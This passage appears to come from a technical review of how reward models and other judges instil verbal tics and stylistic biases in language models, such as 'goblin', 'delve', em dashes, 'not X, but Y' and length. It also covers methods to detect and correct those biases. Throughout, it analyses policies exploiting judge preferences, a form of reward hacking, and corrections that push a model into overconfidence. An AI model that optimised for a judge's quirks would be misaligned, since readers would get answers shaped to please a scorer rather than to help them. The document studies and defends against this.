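| "Valid, valued, and cared for" | AI and human labels | Indirect | None |
| "Goblin" | Undisclosed | Strong, but only from the developer | None |
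| "Delve", "nuanced" and similar words | Human raters | Weak | Mostly negative |
| "Not X, but Y" | Reward models and prompted judges | Good for some judges | None |
| Em dash | Unknown | None | Very thin |

### Reassurance in over-trained models

The oldest case comes from Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues report that too much training made their policies overly harsh in answering harmful requests, or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of those answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy said no, explained why, and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

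The boilerplate appeared in responses to the harmful prompts, where the labels came from a language model, so those labels are a likely cause. One of the labelling model's principles was to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and a reassuring sentence probably helps an answer fit that description.

The researchers' comparison comes close to swapping the judge. Other policies learned from human labels for both qualities, with the same prompts and settings, and gave canned refusals instead of reassurance. But the policies trained on AI labels started from a model fine-tuned on answers that another model had revised, while the others started from a pretrained model. The reassurance may already have been in the revised answers.

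The policies seemed to improve after the researchers rewrote some of the labelling principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its verdicts were close to 0% or 100%, and the policies learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting every verdict to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% verdict corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points between the reward model's scores for two answers, while a 60% verdict corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. The limit therefore weakens the push towards anything the labelling model favours, including reassurance.

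All of this suggests that the phrase came from the AI labels, but the researchers describe the improvements only as qualitative. They don't report how often the phrase appeared before or after training, or how the same answer scored with and without it.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin", a habit that few auditors would have thought to test for. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and in November 2025 staff began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The post gives no absolute rates, but they were presumably low, because the company did not find the numbers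 especially alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and a second analysis found where the goblins were concentrated. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which worked through a system prompt. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between the two rates:

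$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. This difference alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which may be enough to produce some of the mentions. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

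With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

The post doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward were unrelated to the signal, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur only about 1% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but more likely than that figure suggests, because the investigators picked this signal from an unstated number of others.

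These comparisons hold the task fixed, but the outputs can differ in more than the word "goblin". An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful overall, so a reward for playfulness would score it higher even if the word itself had no effect. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same output and scoring both versions would show whether the word matters. The post reports neither such a test nor the size of the difference in scores.

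The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, the investigators tracked mentions in both conditions during training. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour, which is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer.

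Such transfer can mislead an auditor who compares prompts the judge scored with prompts it didn't. Suppose the share of answers containing creature words rises from 2% to 6% on scored prompts and from 0.02% to 0.06% on the others. The rise in percentage points is a hundred times larger on the scored prompts, but both rates tripled, so an auditor who compares ratios could wrongly conclude that the reward had no effect. The same pattern would appear if some other part of training had made creature words more common everywhere. Only a second run without the reward could rule that out, and the post doesn't report one.

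Training on the model's own outputs probably spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers earn higher rewards, some of those answers contain the tic, and the model learns to produce it more often. Some of the model's outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes it use the word even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

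By this stage, a later model can have the habit without ever being trained on the reward. Its developer would find mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data and might reasonably trace the habit to the teacher model's answers. Those answers would be the immediate source, but the teacher had learned the habit from a reward.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it still overused these words. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded, so the old system prompt can't explain the increase. For Codex, the company added an instruction, printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession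 may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of these or any other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

No other case in this area connects a reward to a particular word so directly, but all the evidence comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check the counts or rerun the training. The post also doesn't explain what produced the reward signal. A prompted judge may have scored how well each answer fitted the Nerdy instructions, or a reward model may have learned from human votes. In the second case, the preference would have started with people who enjoyed the metaphors. Nor does the post explain why the model began using goblins rather than some other playful image.

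### "Delve" and the taste of human raters

"Delve" became notorious much earlier. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason (which excluded "omicron", for example). They then kept the words that GPT-3.5 also overused in abstracts it wrote. This left 21 words, including "delves", which had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

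They then looked for the source. The words were far rarer in arXiv abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the model wasn't simply reproducing their frequencies in such text. The researchers also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of the people who rate answers, for example in Nigeria, but found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. That test had little power for a word as rare as "delve", because most of the samples contained about a million words each and the 2020 abstracts used "delve" only about 0.6 times per million.

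The next comparison used Llama 2, which Meta had released as both a base model and a chat model. The researchers measured how predictable human abstracts and GPT-3.5's versions of them were to each model, with lower scores meaning more predictable. For the base model, the two were about equally predictable (1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for GPT-3.5's versions). For the chat model, GPT-3.5's versions were clearly more predictable (0.886 against 1.051). The later training had evidently moved Llama towards this kind of prose, but the cause could have been supervised fine-tuning or training on human preferences. The measure also covers the whole text, so it provides little evidence about "delve" in particular.

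The researchers tested human taste by having 201 people in India choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. The result was inconclusive. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, participants tended to choose the other version, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. The abstracts may also have been worse because GPT-3.5 was instructed to include certain words when writing them.

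The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), has a better design. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 abstracts, then compared the frequency of every word. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruction-tuned model's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on its percentage increase, so an abstract with many words that had increased sharply had a high total.

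The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded versions that contained any of the 21 notorious words or had an unsuitable length, then paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score. The high- and low-scoring versions averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could hardly have influenced the choice. The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire to rate answers. Nearly half failed the attention checks or other criteria. The rest gave 4,039 ratings, which favoured the versions with more of the other words under study by 52.4% to 47.6%.

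The researchers report this as highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.2, but that value measures the distance from zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. The z-value implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5% and includes an even split. The preference may be real, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

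Even if this preference is real, it looks too small to explain the changes in Llama. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 points for an abstract full of these words. Training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of such an abstract by about 2.6, whereas "nuanced" became more than eighty times as frequent. Participants also seemed to dislike "nuanced", since they chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word and 54.5% of the time otherwise.

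Several things could explain the gap. The raters who shaped Llama worked before "nuanced" became a recognised sign of AI writing, and may have liked it more than the participants did in 2025. A reward model can also exaggerate what raters prefer, as one did with hedges. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also have contained the word. The base and tuned models differ in all these respects, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right, and the experiment tested people rather than a trained judge. Wu and colleagues also regard the mechanism behind such words as unsettled.

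A judge can also get a preference for certain words from its base model, as the Gemma and Llama reward models did. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to a question about the best thing. All ten tended to score more common words higher, which the paper suggests may be a leftover from pretraining. The pattern held in only two of the ten once the researchers allowed for common words being more positive on average. Even there, a preference for common words would work against a rare word like "delve".

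If raters are the source, whether their preferences are a bias depends on whose taste counts. Juzek and Ward point out that the raters often live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. They also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

### Judges and "not X, but Y"

Readers also complain about sentences that deny one thing to assert another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure of self-correction, attributes the overuse of this pattern mainly to training. The paper acknowledges that its case against preference training extends research on the word "delve" to a sentence pattern, and it doesn't compare base models with trained ones. Two studies from October 2026 provide more direct evidence about the judges.

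Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version of the pattern. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a set of human texts, though the texts answered different prompts. The researchers also asked whether the context called for each use. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is helpful to a user who has just upgraded the CPU in vain. It is unnecessary if nobody had suspected the CPU. By this test, 52.8% of 307 uses by the models were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by people. (A Claude model assigned the first round of labels to the models' uses, and the researchers audited them.)

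They then edited the answers to make near-matched pairs. One edit changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which alters only the order. Where the construction was unneeded, three of five reward models chose the original order in 68.3% to 76.8% of the pairs that weren't tied. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. The first three still preferred the original order when the researchers included only pairs whose versions had equal quality ratings.

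A second edit deleted the rejected alternative and left only Y. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared the versions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. When nothing in the context called for the contrast, Claude still favoured keeping it, with an average score of 0.630, while GPT-6.1 Sol was close to indifferent at 0.519. Both judges gave almost the same scores when the contrast was useful, so their preferences evidently had little to do with whether the reader needed it.

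These tests show what some judges reward, but not that any of those judges trained the five commercial models. In open models, Peng and colleagues found that the pattern tended to become more frequent during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the example answers used in fine-tuning probably contributed too.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tracked the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Its rate rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026, and papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts used it even more. They also report that raters in open preference data favour the phrase, as do open reward models. The preference data comes from four datasets, two judged by GPT-4-class models and two by people.

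Two of the researchers read a sample of sentences without knowing the source of each. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoyed them. At the 2026 rate, a 7,000-word paper contains about seven uses. If each has a 10% chance of annoying the reader, the chance that at least one does is about 52%. The researchers found a similar rate, with about half of the 2026 papers containing a use that annoyed a given reader.

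Zamaraeva and colleagues think the habit survives preference training because a rater who compares two answers may like the precision of a single contrast and never see the tenth. The same could be true of goblins, since one mention in an answer can be charming. An auditor who shows people isolated matched pairs would also miss the effect of repetition, and could conclude that readers like the expression as much as the judge does. For verbal tics, it makes sense to show people two series of answers from the policy, one with the habit and one without, and ask which they would rather keep reading.

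### The em dash, from pretraining to preference

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, argues that models' em dashes are a remnant of markdown, the plain-text formatting common on GitHub, Stack Exchange and similar sites. Markdown uses various dashes to mark boundaries between pieces of text, and a model trained on a lot of it might acquire a general tendency to do the same. A model told to write plain prose drops headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. On this account, pretraining supplied the habit and preference training then made it stronger or weaker.

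To test the first half, Freeburg had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write about ten essays each. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced none in 9,241. Four dashes are very little evidence. If both models had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The base model's rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, was well below the average of 3.23 in eight published human essays. A model trained on ordinary prose could easily produce four em dashes without any influence from markdown.

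The comparison also counts against the second half of the argument, since the tuned model used fewer dashes than the base model. Freeburg responds that the effect of preference training depends on the developer. Across twelve tuned models, the dash rate ranged from zero for two Llama models to 10.62 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1. But developers differ in their pretraining text, example answers and much else, so the differences in dash rate can't be attributed to a judge.

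An instruction to avoid markdown barely affected GPT-4.1, which still wrote 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 to 0.19. The first result fits the idea that the em dash passes as punctuation, but Claude seems to have treated it as formatting. The theory can explain both results by differences in training, which the paper concedes makes it hard to test. The paper also discusses rival explanations, such as the many em dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books, or raters who think that prose with em dashes sounds educated.

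The paper assumes that raters and judges prefer em dashes but doesn't test this. An easy test would be to show them matched pairs of texts, one with em dashes and the other with commas, colons or full stops in their place. A preference for the dashes would support the second half of the argument, whether or not markdown was their original source.

### Finding the words that changed

An auditor can list a few layout features in advance, but a verbal tic could be any of tens of thousands of words. The practical approach is to find candidates by counting words, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama. The auditor gives the same prompts to the checkpoints from before and after training on verdicts, then compares how often each word appears in their answers. With 20,000 words and a 5% significance level, about 1,000 would appear to have changed by chance alone, so the candidates are worth confirming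 on a second set of prompts.

Topics can create false candidates too. "Radar" was among the words that increased most in the Llama comparison, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the subject. Counting how many different prompts produce a word helps to catch such cases. A word that appears once in each of 40 unrelated answers is a better candidate for a tic than one that appears 40 times in answers to two prompts, which probably comes from the topic.

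To learn where a word came from, the auditor needs its starting rate, which is hard to measure by counting. If a word appears on average once in two million words of output, its absence from a smaller sample proves very little. With access to the model's probabilities, the auditor can take sentences in which the trained policy wrote "goblin", stop just before the word, and measure how likely each earlier checkpoint was to write it there. A noticeable probability in the base model points to pretraining. If the probability first jumps during supervised fine-tuning, the auditor can search the example answers for the source. If it jumps only during training on the judge's verdicts, the auditor can then test the judge on matched pairs.

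## Removing an inherited style and checking that it is gone

A developer who has traced a style to the judge can act at several points, from the judge's instructions to the finished model. Fixing the judge removes the cause, but it does little to change a policy that has already learned the style. Suppose a policy uses bullets in 70% of its answers, and the developer continues training it with a judge whose scores no longer depend on bullets. If the KL penalty keeps the policy near its current state, the rate stays near 70%, because a bonus of zero leaves the odds of using bullets unchanged.

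The developer therefore has to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the judge's verdicts. If no such checkpoint survives, a temporary penalty on the style can make it less frequent. Reducing the style's rate from 70% to 42% multiplies its odds by about 0.31, which requires a penalty of about 0.12 points at β = 0.1.

### Choosing where to intervene

| Where | For | Against |
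|---|---|---|
| The judge's instructions or rubric | Cheap, and easy for others to inspect | Works only for prompted judges, and a rule against one style can favour its opposite |
| The judge's training data | Can reach features that no program can count, such as jargon | Requires new pairs and a retrained judge, whose other preferences may shift |
| The judge's scores | Leaves the judge as it is | Requires a feature that a program can measure |
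| A penalty in the policy's reward | Takes one line of code | The developer has to guess its size |
| Weaker optimization | Limits every bias, including unknown ones | Limits improvements in quality too |
| Several judges | Preferences that the judges don't share partly cancel out | Shared preferences remain, and each judge adds to the cost |
| The system prompt | Works at once on a finished model | The policy keeps the habit |

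The natural first fix for a prompted judge is to change its instructions. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their labelling principles, and their policies then seemed to improve. But wording can have unintended effects. In Soumik's tests, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it favour padded answers. The developer should rerun the matched pairs with the new instructions and check that the judge hasn't started to penalize the style where readers want it.

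Weakening the optimization, for example by raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, lowers the odds multiplier for a bonus of 0.41 points from about 58 to 2.25. It also lowers the multiplier for an answer whose content earns a full extra point, from about 22,000 to 7, so the policy loses some quality along with the style.

Averaging scores from several judges reduces a stylistic bias when the judges' tastes differ. If three judges on the same scale change a response's score by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 points for using bullets, the average bonus is only 0.2. If all three add 0.4, the average bonus is still 0.4. The scores need a common scale before averaging, or the judge with the widest spread will dominate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* cites earlier work in which using ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it.

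A system prompt instruction to avoid the style is useful while developers work on a better fix, as when OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins. The instruction's effect varies by model, and the style can return in any application whose prompt doesn't include it.

### Retraining the judge on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models with pairs in which only the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate length from content more explicitly. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, discarded the original labels and had a small reward model choose again. The verdicts they worked with therefore came from a model. For a longer, preferred answer A and a shorter answer B, the method works like this:

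1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning, in several versions. It also writes versions of B at A's length.
2. If the reward model reverses its choice in more than half of the new comparisons, the researchers attribute the original choice to length. This happened in 47% of pairs.
3. For those pairs, they add training examples in which B beats the shortened A.
4. They also add examples in which A beats a version of the same length with worse content, such as missing details.

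The researchers then fine-tuned an existing reward model on about 412,000 examples. This raised its accuracy from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. They also used PPO to train two policies from the same starting model, one with the original reward model and one with the repaired version. Answers averaged 2,048 in length with the original and 1,118 with the repaired version (the paper gives no unit), and the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were 19% and 37%. Because this comparison in effect swaps one judge for another, it is good evidence that the repair shortened the answers.

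It is weaker evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise quality. An accuracy of 49% on pairs is about chance, and the repaired model scored only 51% on RewardBench, up from 49%. Still, short answers alone don't explain the higher win rate. A policy trained with a two-head reward model wrote even shorter answers, averaging 1,026, and won only 12% of comparisons.

The third step is the risky one, because GPT-4o-mini may have dropped a useful detail while shortening A. If so, the reward model may have a good reason to switch to B, and the new example then teaches it to undervalue A's content. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them. They acknowledge that the method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

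### Subtracting the preference from the scores

When a program can measure the feature, the developer can leave the judge alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this for length in three steps:

1. Collect answers that the judge has scored, and record the length of each.
2. Estimate the average score of answers at each length.
3. Subtract that estimate from the score of every answer of that length.

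If $f(\ell)$ is the fitted score at length $\ell$, the corrected score is

$$r'(y) = r(y) - f(|y|).$$

Here is an invented example with six answers. The best-fitting straight line is 0.5 points plus 0.01 per word.

| Answer | Words | Score | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 200 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| D | 200 | 2.8 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
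| E | 300 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| F | 300 | 3.8 | 3.5 | +0.3 |

Answer F had the highest original score. After the correction, answer B ranks first because it exceeds the usual score for its length by the most.

Real scores rarely follow a straight line as answers get longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that, in reward models trained on Anthropic's human labels, scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. A correction based on a line fitted to the short answers would subtract far too much from the long ones. Huang and colleagues allow for curves by fitting a separate line around each length, giving the most weight to the nearest answers and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores can be enough to estimate the curve.

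They used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO. The results below are for FsfairX, a reward model trained on human and AI labels. The fixed penalty was 0.001 points per character. Lengths are in characters, win rates are AlpacaEval's length-corrected figures, and the last column is an average over eight other benchmarks.

| Scores used | Llama 3 8B: length | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: length | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: benchmarks |
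|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,967 | 23.9% | 1,521 | 47.0% | 63.7 |
| Original | 2,404 | 41.8% | 2,365 | 62.8% | 58.9 |
| Fixed penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,491 | 67.5% | 60.5 |
| Fitted correction | 1,867 | 51.4% | 1,798 | 69.5% | 60.8 |

The Gemma results suggest that some extra length was worth keeping. The fitted correction left answers 18% longer than before DPO, yet they won more often than the shorter answers from the fixed penalty. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so human readers might disagree.

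A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust for the scale of each judge's scores. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank chat models, the same penalty had no effect on one reward model and made another's rankings worse. The fitted correction adapts to each judge, and it also works for other countable features. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by nearly two points.

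*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* corrects for length while training the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from length alone. The reward model trains on human labels, with an extra loss that reduces the correlation between its scores and that prediction. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 57% to 66% where they had preferred the shorter one. DPO on this reward model's verdicts produced answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 for an ordinary reward model, and a higher length-corrected win rate (62.2% against 58.6%).

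All these corrections treat length as irrelevant to quality. Suppose that in the invented example, half of the slope is there because longer answers really are more useful. The developer should then subtract only half of the fitted score, which leaves F with 2.05 and B with 1.25, so F wins again. Huang and colleagues include a constant for this purpose, but the developer can't work out its value from the judge's scores and needs matched pairs and human votes to find it.

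### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can reduce the style it targets but damage the policy in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The judge was a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, whose training data people and AI had curated together. The researchers subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens, and ran four random seeds for each λ value (0, 4 and 8).

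| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so ordinary GRPO didn't cause the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was the same with and without the penalty, and sycophancy didn't change reliably. If the confidence figures come from the trivia questions, the model's overconfidence grew from 24 to 43 percentage points.

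Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which suppressing one bias moves the policy towards another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models already give higher scores to a confident tone. The policy can therefore still raise its score by sounding confident once longer answers no longer help.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, but not that the judge's preference for confidence was the reason. A strong penalty might harm factual answers under any judge, for instance by discouraging the model from working out an answer before giving it. A run that kept the penalty but replaced the judge's scores with random ones would help separate these explanations. The penalty may also have been too strong. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens was worth 2.7 points, and the researchers chose that coefficient without estimating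 how much this judge favoured length.

The experiment used one small policy and one judge, and a larger model might keep its accuracy better. It also tracked only a short list of features, so other habits may have changed unnoticed.

### Why fixed answers can't show whether a correction worked

Developers often test a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers. If they estimated the correction on the same set, the judge will almost certainly pass the test for the target feature, because they chose the correction to remove that feature's influence in that set. Developers need to know how the policy will write after training, which also depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers.

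Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the corrected judge against one trained with the original.

| Quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

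Their first theorem states that no test on fixed answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a judge whose score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which are unrelated in the fixed answers. The corrected judge leaves out length. The researchers then apply the same two judges to four starting policies. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, because those answers stay the same.

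The trained policies do differ. Removing the reward for length also removes the push it gave towards other features that correlate with length in a policy's answers. The table slightly modifies the paper's example, with β = 1, correlations of 0.5 and changes measured in standard deviations.

| In the starting policy, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
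| Worse | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| Worse and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| Better and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the paper's version, longer answers are more confident, so confidence falls after the correction. Its definition of substitution counts a change in either direction.)

The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty, that the features are distinct, and that the fixed answers come from a different source than the starting policy. It proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. If the fixed answers do come from the starting policy, a developer who knows β can predict the result of training by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. That prediction becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting policy hardly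 ever produced.

The second theorem states that measuring quality and the other unwanted features in the trained policies' own answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem assumes that the developer has a measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted features, and nobody has either. It also relies on averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on half its answers and less confident on the other half.

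The researchers also found the problem in two published corrections, which they tested on five reward models using best-of-n. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the fitted correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before.

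Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlations between length and score within each prompt matter more than the overall correlation. A fit across all prompts mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting should reduce this problem.

The effect on the selected answers varied. The length-corrected win rate fell below its uncorrected level in two cases and rose above it in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, which three of the researchers had helped develop, improved quality with four of the five reward models.

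Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction, so it is unclear how many of the corrections worked. Five, including the two just described, showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's quality.

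### When the style was useful

A correction that makes the judge indifferent to a style can go too far, because readers may like the style too. Suppose a judge prefers the bulleted version in 80% of matched pairs, for both instructions and essays. Readers prefer it in 80% of the instruction pairs but only 30% of the essay pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the developer should leave the scores for instructions unchanged and subtract about 2.2 points from bulleted essays. Subtracting about 1.1 points in both cases would penalize useful lists in instructions and still leave too many in essays.

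If quality falls after a correction, the developer can look for the cause by trying weaker versions that subtract a quarter, half or three quarters of the original amount. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a similar comparison. If quality recovers at half strength, the full correction was too large. If even a quarter lowers quality, the style probably carried useful information about quality, and the developer should drop the correction or limit it to prompts where readers dislike the style.

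### Checking the corrected judge and the new policy

The following procedure starts with the cheapest tests:

1. Write down the target style, the other features to watch and how small a change in each counts as no change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting and known verbal tics belong on the list too.
2. Run matched pairs for every listed feature on the corrected judge, and compare its choices with people's. Check whether the correction has changed the spread of the scores, since a wider spread has the same effect as a smaller β.
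3. Draw 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts from the starting policy. Have the original and corrected judges each choose the best one, and compare the two sets of winners on style and accuracy.
4. If the corrected judge passes, train one policy with each judge from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and several random seeds.
5. Give both policies new prompts. Measure the target style, the other listed features and accuracy, and have people compare the answers.
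6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a second starting model that has a different base model and different fine-tuning data.

Step 3 takes little compute because both judges score the same answers. But it can miss a habit that the starting policy rarely shows, so a developer still needs to do step 4 before relying on the correction.

The accuracy tests should include open-ended questions. In the GRPO experiment, the damage showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. The tests also need enough questions. If two policies are right about half the time and answer separate sets of 500 questions, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,100 questions per policy. Giving both policies the same questions usually reduces the number required.

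A correlation in existing answers can suggest features to watch, but it can't replace the measurements in step 5. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy didn't reliably change in their GRPO experiment, although this correlation suggested that a length penalty might increase it. To find habits that nobody listed, the developer can compare how often each word appears in the two policies' answers.

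The second starting model matters because the same corrected judge can help one model and harm another. If the results differ, the developer can still use the correction for the model on which it worked, but should repeat the check whenever the base model or fine-tuning data changes. If the target style has become less common but another unwanted style has become more common, correcting both together and rerunning the procedure is safer, because correcting the second style separately could bring back the first.
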